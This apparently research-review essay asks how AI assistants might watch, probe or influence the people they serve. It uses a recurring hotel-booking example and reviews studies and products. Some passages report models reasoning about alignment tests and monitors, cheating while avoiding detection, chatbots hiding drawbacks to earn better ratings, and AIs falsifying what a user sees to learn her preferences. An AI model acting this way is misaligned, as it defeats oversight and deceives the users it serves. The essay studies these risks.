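OpenAI describes a related pattern in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). Over part of its training, o3 went from writing that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of such tests to doing so in 20.6%. It also wrote more about possible monitors and hidden checks, sometimes calling them "watchers". In one test, the model reasoned more about evaluation as training went on when researchers told it that a high score would block its deployment, but not when they told it that a low score would.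 This fits the idea that a model attends to its overseers when they could affect its choice, although it is only one test.

Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies it sampled, and says the reasoning does no harm in itself. After safety training, the rate fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in one test but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in another. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the large drop means that the model stopped thinking this way or just stopped writing it down. Other findings suggest that the latter is possible. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on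 a training task while its internal activity showed it thinking about how to avoid detection.

### The human simulator

An AI whose objective is its overseer's approval may need to know what she believes as well as what she likes. This worry comes from the Alignment Research Center's 2021 work on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

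Suppose people train a model to answer questions and reward the answers that look right to them. The model could score well by reporting what it knows, or by working out what the person would conclude from the evidence available to them and giving that answer. A model that does the second is called a *human simulator*. When people are right, nobody can tell the two kinds of model apart by their answers. The answers differ only when people are mistaken, which is when an honest answer would be most useful.

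Alice asks Rob whether the hotel is quiet. She has read only the hotel's website, which promises peace and quiet, but Rob has seen a notice about night-time roadworks. An honest Rob mentions the roadworks, whereas a human simulator tells her the hotel is quiet because she would mark that answer as correct.

To do this well, Rob has to know which pages Alice has read, what she tends to believe and what she never checks. This gives the human simulator a use for surveillance that an honest Rob doesn't have. An honest Rob might want to know that she is a light sleeper, but it can report the roadworks without knowing what she has read. This link to surveillance is an inference, and a crude simulator might need only a model of the average customer. Højmark and colleagues raise a similar concern that a model seeking a flawed grader's approval will pursue what looks correct rather than what is correct,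 and that training can't penalise it for this as long as it anticipates the grader accurately.

### Learning attitudes and changing them

An AI might gain from learning what someone wants or from changing it. Causal influence diagrams distinguish the two. Value of information applies only to variables that the decision does not affect. Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* for influence, which is possible in a graph exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the agent's utility. In a graph with one decision, therefore, no variable can have both. Rob can learn Alice's present tastes before it acts, but its action can change only her future tastes, which it can't yet observe.

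One example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It benefits from knowing the user's original opinions. The posts can also change those opinions, which in turn affects what the user clicks on, so the system may have a reason to shape them. For example, emotional users may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong feelings could bring in more clicks. The system would then partly replace surveillance with influence, making users more predictable instead of finding out more about them.

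Whether Rob has a reason to change Alice's tastes depends on which tastes count. If Rob's goal is to give her what she wanted before it got involved, it gains nothing by changing her mind. If the goal is to give her whatever she wants by the time she travels, Rob could praise the easiest hotel to book until she wants that one. If the goal is a high star rating, Rob could ask her for it just after the free breakfast. Holtman warns that agents that accept corrections from people have a reason to manipulate those people into corrections that make a high score easier to get.

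If Alice's later tastes count towards Rob's goal, Rob has a reason to learn how easily she is persuaded, because this affects how far it can shift those tastes. If only her original tastes count, her persuadability is worth knowing only when it is a clue to something else. An interest in how to persuade Alice, as opposed to what she likes, would therefore be a warning sign about Rob's objective.

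In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learned to recognise the users on whom encouragement would work. In a separate setting, users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying cigarettes. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them would go ahead, because the simulated users who did so enjoyed themselves and gave better ratings.

Removing an AI's incentive to influence people can increase the need for information about them. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The recommender then gains nothing by changing anyone's opinions, but somebody has to build that model first.

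An AI can also use influence to learn. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues distinguishes between interventions that raise an agent's utility directly and those that give it better information. For example, Rob might put Alice in a room above the bar for one night just to find out whether she minds the noise.

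## How would it find out: by asking, watching or testing?

Having Alice spend a night above the bar is a slow and unpleasant way to find out whether she minds noise. Rob could instead ask her or read the hotel reviews she has written. An AI that needs to know what someone wants can usually ask, watch or run a test, and how much surveillance it does depends largely on which of these is easiest and most reliable.

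### Choosing the next question

*Active preference learning* means learning what someone wants by choosing which questions or situations to put to them. The AI starts by assigning a probability to each possible value of θ, which represents what the person might want. It draws up a set of possible questions, scores each by how much the answer should help, and asks the one with the highest score. It then raises the probability of the values that would have made the person's answer likely, lowers the rest, and repeats the process.

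The questions don't have to be in words. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), for example, each question is a pair of actions, and the person picks the one they prefer.

One common score is *information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce the AI's uncertainty about θ. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H and counted in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If b is the AI's present belief and b′ is its belief after hearing answer r, the information gain of question q is

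IG(q) = H(b) − Σ p(r) × H(b′)

The other common score is *expected value of information* (EVOI), the amount by which the answer should improve the decision. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019), it is

EVOI(q) = Σ p(r) × EU\*(b′) − EU\*(b)

where EU\*(b) is the expected utility of the best recommendation the AI can make on belief b. This is the gap between the two sides of Good's inequality, applied to a single question. It also tells the AI when to stop, which is when no question has an EVOI above its cost.

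The two scores can differ widely. Suppose Alice is either sociable or a homebody, with equal probability, so Rob has one bit of uncertainty about her. If Rob asks whether she likes parties, her answer fits her type 90% of the time. Rob will then be 90% sure which type she is, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the question yields 0.53 bits. If her answer fit her type only 60% of the time, the question would yield 0.03 bits.

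Now suppose the hotel is up four flights of stairs. It is worth 40 to Alice if she doesn't mind stairs and −30 if she does, and Rob thinks these are equally likely. The hotel also has a lively bar, which adds 5 if she is sociable and subtracts 5 if she is a homebody. The hotel's average value is 5, so Rob would book it. Learning that she likes parties would raise the average to 9, and learning that she doesn't would lower it to 1. Rob would book in both cases, so the 0.53 bits have no value because they can't change his decision.

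Suppose Rob can ask only a vague question about stairs, which Alice answers truly 60% of the time. One answer raises the average to 12 and the other lowers it to −2, in which case Rob doesn't book. Rob can therefore expect 6, which is 1 more than without asking. A learner that maximises information gain would ask Alice about her social life, while one that maximises EVOI would ask about the stairs.

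The same thing happens in the base example, where the hotel is worth anything from −40 to 60. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) uses yes-or-no questions about whether an outcome is worth more than some amount. The question with the highest information gain is whether the hotel is worth more than 10, because it splits the range in half and yields one bit. Asking whether the hotel is worth more than zero yields only 0.97 bits, but it is worth the full 8 to Rob, compared with 7.5 for the first question.

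That difference is small, but the learners then diverge. Suppose Alice says that the hotel is worth more than zero to her. A learner using EVOI stops, because nothing else she could say would change the booking. One using information gain asks whether the hotel is worth more than 30, then perhaps more than 45. Each answer yields another full bit of information but can't improve the booking. In this sense, an information-gain learner asks for more than its task requires. This is inferred from the two formulas, since the research mainly treats them as competing engineering choices. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023), for instance, lists both among the scores a recommender might use.

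There are two reasons to use information gain. *QUIVER* (2026), a method for choosing between designs that trade off several aims, uses low entropy as a stand-in for good decisions, because an AI that is surer of someone's preferences is more likely to recommend the right thing. The usual form of EVOI also covers only the next question and decision, so it can miss the later value of information. Whether Alice likes parties could matter for her next birthday, even if it has no bearing on which hotel she books now. But this reasoning could justify learning nearly anything about a person, since nearly anything might be useful some day.

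What the AI tries to find out depends a lot on what the designers tell it to be uncertain about. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023), a language model proposes questions and the system picks the one with the highest expected reduction in entropy, which here measures uncertainty about which decision is right for the user. By that measure, the question about parties would score zero, because only the stairs determine whether Rob should book.

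A chatbot may also ask questions even if nobody has given it a score. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) studies how models' differing preferences about what to find out shape a sequence of questions. The questions such a chatbot asks may therefore depend partly on which model its developers used.

### What asking costs

In the base example, suppose answering a question takes 2 units of Alice's time. Asking is then worth 16 rather than 18. If Rob could learn the same thing by watching her without her noticing, it would get the full 18.

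The 2 units count against asking because Rob cares about Alice's time, so in this case being considerate gives it a reason to spy. The figure of 18 doesn't include whatever Alice loses by being watched, which a Rob that served all her preferences would also have to subtract.

Watching is also less reliable than asking. Suppose Rob reads Alice's yes or no correctly with probability a, and that this probability doesn't depend on what the hotel is worth to her. Rob can then expect 18a − 8(1 − a), where the 8 is the loss from booking hotels she doesn't want. Watching beats asking only if Rob is right more than about 92% of the time, and it beats booking without finding out what she wants only if Rob is right more than about 69% of the time.

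Rob can also combine watching and asking. Suppose Rob can learn from watching only whether the hotel's value is below −10, between −10 and 10, or above 10. It then has to ask only in the middle case, which comes up one time in five.

| What Rob does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Books without finding out | 10 |
| Watches and reads Alice correctly 80% of the time | 12.8 |
| Asks every time | 16 |
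| Watches first and asks only in the middle case | 17.6 |
| Watches and always reads her correctly | 18 |

A developer who measures an assistant by how seldom it bothers people gives it a reason to watch them instead of asking. Asking looks better when one answer covers many decisions. If Alice says once that she never wants a room on a main road, the assistant can use that answer for every trip she takes without asking again.

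*Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), a paper on robots that estimate what a person believes about them, describes asking the person directly as "intrusive and potentially inefficient". As an alternative, it offers a model of how the person's beliefs change with what they have presumably seen. This is a strange use of "intrusive", because Alice can decline to answer a question but can't decline to be modelled if she doesn't know it is happening.

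### When people want to be understood

Watching people unnoticed has a drawback, because they won't try to teach a watcher they don't know about. In the office-supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human made one paperclip and one staple as a signal to the robot. If she hadn't known it was watching, she would have made two paperclips, which would have misled the robot and reduced her payoff from 51 to 47.84. Rob may likewise learn more from Alice if she knows what it is trying to find out.

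How clearly people communicate can matter more than how well they choose. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone choose repeatedly between four options. The person requests an option, the robot decides which one to take, and only the person sees whether it succeeded. One simulated person followed a crude rule of requesting the same option after a win and switching at random after a loss. Without the robot, someone following this rule keeps wasting a fixed share of their choices. But the robot can work out from each request exactly how the last choice turned out, so it can do the planning.

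Over 50 rounds, the robot and this crude chooser together averaged 3.5 fewer wins than they would have had by always picking the best option. The best strategy without a robot averaged 3.2 fewer. Among the strategies Chan and colleagues tried, those whose early requests revealed more about the best option had smaller shortfalls with help (correlation −0.82).

This favours asking, or at least watching openly, whenever Alice is willing to help and can easily tell Rob things. A plain "no, too noisy" helps Rob in the same way that the crude rule helped the robot.

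### When people don't know, or won't say

Asking people what they want assumes that they know. Chan and colleagues were mainly interested in people who are still finding out what they like. Helping someone who already knows is easy in theory, because the robot can choose whatever they request most often, but this can fail with someone who is still learning. Suppose Alice has one bad night at a hotel that would usually suit her, and after that always asks for the hotel where she has had the best experience so far. A robot that follows her most frequent request can keep her in the second-best hotel forever.

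In simulations, helping learners as though they already knew their own preferences was worse than not helping at all for nearly every learning strategy. When robots that accounted for learning could either choose for the person or let the person choose, they first tried all the options so that the person could experience them. They then let the person choose, watched which options the person picked, and finally settled on the apparent favourite. For Alice, this would mean a few trips to different hotels, followed by a period in which the robot watched which ones she chose. The simulated people were simple programs, so the pattern may not carry over to real travellers.

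People may also know what they want without being able to describe it. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, give the example of an architect, whose goals for a design are usually too complex to spell out. Such a person may also have biases that they can't report because they are unaware of them. Their proposed assistant makes suggestions of the form "have you considered doing this?" and learns from whether the person takes them. When it plans, it considers how much it could learn from each suggestion. It learns the most from suggestions to which different kinds of people react very differently.

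So a suggestion can be a test. Rob might propose a hotel with a rooftop pool partly to see whether Alice thinks it's too expensive. This test is mild, since she can reject the idea and be no worse off. But she can't tell which suggestions Rob expects her to like and which ones it makes to learn about her.

When a robot serves one person and shares their payoff, that person has no reason to lie to it about their preferences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that people can gain by lying when a robot serves several of them at once. Suppose Alice is travelling with a colleague, Ben, and their robot, Rob, must put them in the same hotel. If Rob adds up their preferences, each of them does better by exaggerating their own.

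A theorem from voting theory, proved by Allan Gibbard in 1973, shows why it is hard to avoid giving people a reason to mislead the robot. When people care little about what they show the robot apart from its effect on what the robot does, a deterministic rule can give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do only if it allows just two possible outcomes or lets one person decide. Fickinger and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a robot learned from the routes that two simulated people took across a grid. The second person did best by taking the route they really liked when the two had similar preferences, but did better by taking a misleading route when their preferences were far apart.

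Lying becomes less attractive if people experience the results of their own choices while the robot learns. Suppose someone's favourite option is worth 0.5 to them each time and their second choice 0.4, and that the robot makes a single choice for everyone at the end. If each person gets more than 50 turns before that, choosing something other than their favourite more than a tenth of the time is always worse for them than being honest. Even short demonstrations help somewhat. With three people voting on three options, one ninth of the possible sets of preferences give someone a reason to lie when they announce a preference but not when they have to demonstrate it.

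This gives Rob a reason to trust what people do over what they say, at least when their interests conflict. Fickinger and colleagues don't discuss surveillance, but their result suggests that Rob should look at where Alice and Ben stay when they pay for themselves. Those bookings cost Alice and Ben money, and neither made them to impress Rob. Once they learn that Rob is looking, though, they may start to choose with Rob in mind, so watching is most informative while it is secret.

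### An assistant that learned to follow

Some AI systems have learned to seek out information about a person without being rewarded for doing so. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained pairs of neural networks, each made up of a principal and an assistant, to collect objects on a small grid. Only the principal was given the information about which of two kinds of object to collect. Both networks gained a point for each correct object and lost a point for each wrong one. They had ten moves and could not send each other messages.

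In the second experiment, the principal and the assistant could each see only one square in every direction, and the objects all lay around the edge of a five-by-five grid. The assistant therefore had to stay near the principal to see what the principal was collecting. It learned to move with the principal until an action revealed the kind of object, and then went off to collect that kind by itself. Over ten training runs, each tested on 100 new tasks, the pairs averaged 4.7 points, of which the assistant earned 1.9.

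The assistants learned different behaviours depending on how much reward the pair had to give up to share information. In another experiment, where the assistant could see the whole grid, every move by the principal carried a penalty of 0.4 points. The principal therefore mostly stood still, and the assistant learned to treat standing still as a clue, earning 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. In a third set-up, with a single object, the assistant already knew half the time whether to collect it, so the principal had little reason to volunteer the answer. When the assistant didn't know, it learned to step into the principal's view, which Woodward and colleagues reasonably call asking a question. The principal then moved closer to the object only if it was one to collect.

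These results show that a shared reward and a restricted view are enough to produce following. They don't show that an AI would follow someone it could ask instead, because the networks had no language. The assistants were also worse at working out what real people wanted than what their training partners wanted. Ten volunteers scored 4.2 with an assistant and 3.8 alone, but in 12% of games the assistant went after the wrong objects throughout. Excluding those games, the volunteers did as well as the artificial principals.

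### Cars that nudge

An AI that only watches people learns just what they happen to reveal. It can also learn about a person by taking a *probing action*, which is something it does to see how they react. In the best-known experiment, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues programmed a simulated self-driving car to find out whether a nearby driver was paying attention (*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, 2016).

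The car had models of how an attentive driver and a distracted driver would respond to each of its manoeuvres, and it looked for manoeuvres where the two responses would differ most. It scored each manoeuvre by the information gain about the driver's state plus a weighted term for ordinary goals such as avoiding collisions. The car came up with its own tests. It edged into the driver's lane, braked in front of them, or crept forward at a junction.

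Eight people then drove in a simulator, sometimes concentrating and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Probing identified their state more accurately than passive watching, whether or not they were attentive. Averaged over both methods, the car's estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 66% for attentive drivers and 34% for distracted ones, so its estimates were still often uncertain. When the driver seemed distracted, the car returned to its own lane or braked less hard.

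Sadigh and colleagues didn't test whether people accept being probed, and they warn that some might not react well. Probing could also change what it measures, since a defensive driver may become more aggressive after a car cuts in. A questionnaire can have the same effect, but it doesn't usually put anyone in physical danger.

A later simulation shows that a system that only watches can mistake what a person puts up with for what they want. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* by Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), a human driver who would like to go at 25 metres per second is stuck behind a self-driving car going at about 20. After 50 seconds, a self-driving car that only watched estimated the driver's preferred speed at 19.86, while one that alternated between watching and probing estimated it at 23.56.

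Wang and colleagues object that passive watching yields only "information that the human chooses to exhibit". For anyone who worries about surveillance, that limit makes passive watching attractive. The car in their example also acts on what it learns. If the driver seems to care enough about going fast, the car slows down and blocks the way until the driver changes lanes.

Probing also works on crowds. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, built a simulated robot that moves among people to estimate their personality traits, including extraversion and neuroticism. Compared with a robot that only watched, it cut the average error by 29.2% and the remaining uncertainty by 79.9%. It did this largely by creating close encounters. With one other person on a circular track, it had 2,029 of them, while the passive robot had 82.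 It also steered towards "strangers", the people it was least certain about, because it could learn the most from them. Its advantage shrank among 100 people, because a crowd produces many encounters anyway.

Ji and colleagues also had 20 volunteers each steer one figure through a simulated crowd, without telling them that one of the other figures might be a robot studying them. The robot sorted them into two broad personality types with 70% accuracy, measured against a standard questionnaire. Four in five volunteers said no other figure had behaved unacceptably. The robot could keep only the overall mix of personalities and discard what it had inferred about individuals.

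This robot is a fairly pure case of an information-gain learner. It had no task to do for these people that depended on their personalities, so there was no level of certainty at which further probing would have become pointless. A car with a practical goal may need to learn much less about the people around it. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, simulated a car crossing four lanes of motorway. A planner that knew every driver's hidden traits did much better than one that assumed all drivers were alike. Planners that inferred the traits from how the other cars moved did nearly as well as the one that knew them, even though they got no reward for gathering information.

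### Changing what Alice sees

An assistant can also test someone by altering the information they see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistance games in which neither the human nor the AI sees everything. In the paper, an AI interferes with the human's observations if it could have had the same effects on the world while leaving her better informed.

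In their example, a woman is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about which company made the processor. Both computers have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only the minor preference. The AI can make one of them look like a graphics machine. Her choice then reveals her stronger preference, which the AI can use later when it picks computers for her.

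The AI in this story shares her goals completely. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games like this one, the best possible result requires either the AI to interfere or the human to stop simply choosing what she likes best. She could, for example, use her choice as a code, picking the first computer if she generally prefers graphics machines and the second if she doesn't. The AI would then not need to interfere, but few people would think of such a code, let alone agree on it with their software.

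Letting only the AI send messages doesn't help, because the human has the missing information. If both can send messages freely, there is always a best solution in which the AI never interferes and the human chooses naturally. So the incentive arises because the human has no easy way to answer. Emmons and colleagues caution that real communication takes time and effort, and they have in mind assistants with so many decisions to make that asking about each one would be tiresome.

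In the hotel example, Alice is choosing between two hotels in the city centre and prefers one by 2 units. Rob doesn't know whether she generally prefers the centre or the suburbs, which will make a difference of 10 units on each of her next ten trips. If it guesses, it will be wrong half the time, for an expected loss of 50 units. Asking her would take 2 units of her time, for a net gain of 48. Rob could instead falsely list one of today's hotels as suburban and see which she picks. Half the time she would end up in the hotel she likes less, an average loss of 1 unit, so the net gain would be 49. Asking would have to take less than 1 unit of her time to do better than the trick.

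If the burden on Alice of answering were less than 1 unit, Rob would do better to ask. The 49 also assumes that she never finds out, which is unlikely if she picks the hotel described as quiet and suburban and arrives to find it opposite the central station.

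## How closely do present assistants watch the people they serve?

Some assistants already watch their users' screens all day. If Rob could watch Alice's screen this way, it would not need to disguise a hotel. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most general of these assistants, the General User Model (GUM), which writes a profile of a person from whatever appears on their computer.

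### From screenshots to suggestions

GUM takes a screenshot whenever the user types or clicks. A vision model describes in text what is on the screen and what the user seems to be doing. A language model then infers statements about the user from this text, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. For example, it might infer from a wedding invitation that a friend has invited the user to a wedding, with confidence 1.0, and that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, with confidence 0.4. It also estimates how soon each statement will go out of date.

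GUM then searches the profile for older statements on the same subject, favouring recent ones, and revises them. The profile once included the statement that Shaikh periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. After Shaikh sent such a recipe to a colleague during a meeting, GUM changed the statement to say that ice cream recipes regularly distracted him, with a confidence of 10.

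Suppose Rob worked this way. Alice lingers over a review that complains about thin walls, and Rob notes that noise bothers her, with confidence 0.4. Two days later she orders earplugs at three in the morning. Rob finds the earlier note and replaces it with "Alice sleeps badly", with confidence 0.9, although she has never mentioned her sleep to anyone.

Shaikh and colleagues also built an assistant, Gumbo, that uses the profile to offer help unprompted. For each new statement it drafts five suggestions, and for each suggestion it estimates the probability p that the user would find it useful, the benefit B if so, the cost I of a useless interruption, and the cost S of keeping quiet about something useful. It interrupts if

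pB − (1 − p)I > −pS

which is the same as p > I / (B + I + S). If a quiet hotel is worth 8 to Alice, a useless interruption costs her 2, and silence has no extra cost, Rob should speak up whenever it is more than 20% sure. The rule puts a price on bothering her but none on having watched her, because the watching is over by the time the rule applies.

Gumbo makes at most one suggestion a minute. It also starts on the work when that has no irreversible effects, so it might look for shops that rent suits but wouldn't order one.

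### How good the profiles were

In the first test, 18 people each ran GUM on their last 200 emails and judged ten of its statements. They marked 76% as correct, including every statement to which GUM had assigned its highest confidence. GUM inferred from delivery receipts that one participant valued convenience and would pay for it. Another participant said a statement was not wrong, but that it felt "kind of weird" to see it in writing.

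Versions of GUM without retrieval, or without both retrieval and revision, were 73% and 74% accurate, about the same as the full version. The full version did better on its confidence figures, which Shaikh and colleagues measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth. Lower is better, and the full version scored 0.17, against 0.36 without retrieval. However, giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.18, so giving each statement its own figure added very little.

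In the second test, Gumbo watched five people's screens for five days and stayed silent on the first. Participants judged 79% of the statements they checked to be correct, including one saying that a participant was unhappy at work. The Brier score was 0.28, worse than in the first test, mainly because GUM assigned too little confidence to true statements. Underconfidence is probably better than overconfidence in a program that acts on its guesses.

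The participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. Another fifth were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. One participant got a moving plan that took account of their budget, moving date and worries. The plan drew partly on a conversation with a roommate, who had presumably not agreed to have it used this way.

Two of the five participants wanted to keep Gumbo after the study. But all five knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, and one said they would never have installed it for someone they didn't trust. Two sometimes forgot that it was running. Nobody tried a version of Gumbo without the profile, so the study can't show how much the watching improved the suggestions.

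GUM's main privacy safeguard is a filter between the observations and the profile. A language model assesses what the user is disclosing, whom it concerns and who would receive it, then decides whether GUM should keep it. The model looks up the user's habits in the profile to make this decision. If a professor types a banking password, and the profile shows that he discusses money only with his spouse, the filter should block the password. The filter therefore depends on the profile it is supposed to keep private facts out of.

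In the email test, participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy. One participant was surprised to see friends' names. Another, who flagged three statements, said GUM had mistaken a phishing email for a personal interest. In the screen test, one participant objected that the filter had let through sensitive topics merely because the participant had read about and discussed them. Users can edit or delete any statement. The models ran on the research team's own servers, but the team would like future versions to run on users' devices.

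### How much the extra watching helps

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer assistant, Coco, that records screenshots along with mouse and keyboard actions. Coco writes a running summary of what the user is doing and uses GUM to turn the summaries into a lasting profile. It then decides, moment by moment, whether to offer help.

Coco learns from whether people accept or dismiss its offers. From that alone, it could learn to avoid rejection by never offering anything. Shao and colleagues also have it search its records for times when the user got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help, and count these as missed chances to help. The training method therefore needs a record of what people do when the assistant is silent.

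They tested Coco on 108 recorded computer sessions, with a language model playing four kinds of user, from one who wants everything automated to one who wants help only when stuck. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, is high only if an assistant catches most of the moments when the user wants help and seldom offers it at other times. The table compares versions of Coco that could use their record of the user with versions that saw only the current activity. Some versions adapted by writing themselves new rules, and others by adjusting the model's weights.

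| Underlying model | New rules, with record | New rules, without record | Adjusted weights, with record | Adjusted weights, without record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.483 | 0.388 | 0.455 | 0.285 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.433 | 0.398 | 0.314 | 0.295 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 0.321 | 0.304 | 0.349 | 0.325 |

The record helped in all six comparisons, by about 6% to 60%, but in four of them the gain was under 10%. Much of the performance came from seeing the current screen and learning from reactions.

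Shao and colleagues also gave unadapted models the user description on which the simulation was based, which is roughly what a very good questionnaire might produce. The first model scored 0.393 with this description, below the 0.483 that Coco reached by adapting, and the other two models showed the same pattern. This is some evidence that watching how people react can work better than asking them to describe themselves, at least for judging when to interrupt. But adaptation also made the first model interrupt much more readily, raising its false-alarm rate from 5% to 25%.

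Ten real people then used Coco for a week, and an approximate F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The study had no control group, so it's hard to say why. Coco had more records by the end, but it also had more feedback, and the participants had got used to it.

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to use much less information about each user. They had GPT-4.1 play 1,000 invented people, each with a week of daily activities, and trained a small model on about 100,000 of their reactions to an assistant's offers. Once on a user's device, the model adapts only to that person's responses to its offers, such as accepting, ignoring, rating or commenting on them.

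Before training, the model's choice to speak or stay silent matched the simulated user's wishes 14% of the time. Training on the simulated population raised this to 82%, without any data on how a particular user reacted. Adapting to each user raised it only to about 88%. If real people were like this, an assistant could learn most of what it needs about when to speak from people in general, and Rob would have little reason to watch Alice in particular.

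Real people may well differ from one another more than the users GPT-4.1 simulates. When other language models simulated the users, the match fell to 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama-3.1-70B. Xuan and colleagues also showed pairs of replies to 34 volunteers, who preferred the personalised one 62% of the time. But the assistant had personalised those replies for simulated users, so the result doesn't measure how much knowing about the volunteers themselves would have improved the replies.

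### What ordinary text gives away

Even without screenshots, an assistant can learn things that Alice hasn't told it. Much of the research on this goes back to *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab, Vero and colleagues. As *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) recounts, they showed that language models can infer someone's age, location and occupation from indirect clues in their writing.

Later work follows the approach of Staab and colleagues. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives models people's comments and counts how often the model's first guess, or one of its first three, is right. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses a new collection of real Reddit posts, labelled by hand, because Staab and colleagues had kept theirs private. The paper's defence cut the accuracy of open models to below 5%. Only part of the defence works against closed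 models, but it still reduced their accuracy substantially.

Such defences are of limited use to Alice. They suit someone who posts in public and wants to hide from strangers, but she wants Rob to understand her messages. GUM's email test also suggests that an assistant with access to private messages can infer much more than age and occupation, including habits, moods and irritations.

Rob might also reveal private facts about Alice to other people. *InferPriv* (2026) tests whether assistants can do routine tasks without letting the recipient of a message infer sensitive facts about the user. If Rob asks a hotel for a fridge for medicine and a room near the dialysis clinic, the receptionist can guess that Alice has a kidney problem even though Rob never mentioned it.

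### What Dots and Muse can see

Products with far more users now combine several of these methods. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a user gives a Dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do alone. The Dot then keeps working between conversations on its own cloud computer. In October, Dots began to text some users unprompted, without access to their other text conversations. ChatGPT itself can connect to iCloud mail and calendars, bank accounts, credit reports and health records.

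OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published in December, describes assistants called Dots that "find ways to help before you ask". A Dot might notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and start a refund request once the user approves. It can do this only if it knows about the purchase and keeps checking the price. Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager, as Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up*. Keverenge (2026) writes in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Dots will soon have their own email addresses and that OpenAI is working on help during live meetings.

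OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу* (2026), the Ukrainian edition of its release notes, gives a hotel booking as an example of what a Dot can pay for after the user has checked the details and approved with a face or fingerprint scan.

ChatGPT also builds profiles from past conversations. A background process called "dreaming" has chosen what to remember since April 2025. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, the newest version followed users' preferences 71.3% of the time, up from 55.3% in 2025. The gain could come from better use of the same chats, so it doesn't show that more watching helped. Caswell's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* warns that part of the profile is inferred, and reports that OpenAI acknowledges its summary page may not show users everything.

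Meta's rival agent, Muse, launched in the US in September 2026 and is free for most uses. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that the agent acts on details a person mentioned only once. It can turn a saved Instagram recipe into a shopping list and remember friends' dietary restrictions before sending invitations.

Users choose which apps Muse connects to and, for email, whether it can only read or also send. They can tell Muse to forget things. A second agent has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and Meta says it keeps people's conversations with Muse out of its advertising systems. Most of these protections govern where information goes and what Muse does with it. They do little to limit what Muse can infer from the accounts a user has connected.

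Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, presents the wider release of Dots as part of a contest between OpenAI and Meta. If connected accounts make an agent more useful, competition gives both companies a reason to encourage people to connect more accounts.

### Who decided to look

In all of these systems, people decided what to collect. GUM takes a screenshot at every click because Shaikh and colleagues programmed it to, not because a model inside it judged the screenshot worth having. Likewise, OpenAI left Dots off by default for Enterprise customers at launch and had turned them on by default by December. The systems are good evidence that close watching is feasible and moderately good evidence that it is useful. They don't show that an AI will start watching someone because its goal depends on what that person wants.

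Coco comes closest to an exception. Once it decides to offer help, a second agent can search the user's record as it sees fit before writing anything. That agent therefore chooses what to look up, but only in a record that Coco's designers had already chosen to keep. Shao and colleagues tested how well the memory answered questions, but not whether the agent looked up more than it needed.

An experiment could test the AI's own choices by giving Rob access to Alice's inbox, without telling it to read anything, and varying how much the information there is worth. Knowing Alice's view was worth 8 in the base example, 0.5 when Rob was already 90% sure that she wanted the hotel, and nothing when it was certain. If opening the inbox lowers Rob's utility by 1, an AI that responds to the value of information should open it in the first case and leave it closed in the other two. An AI that opens it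 every time is probably following a habit, such as checking every available source before answering.

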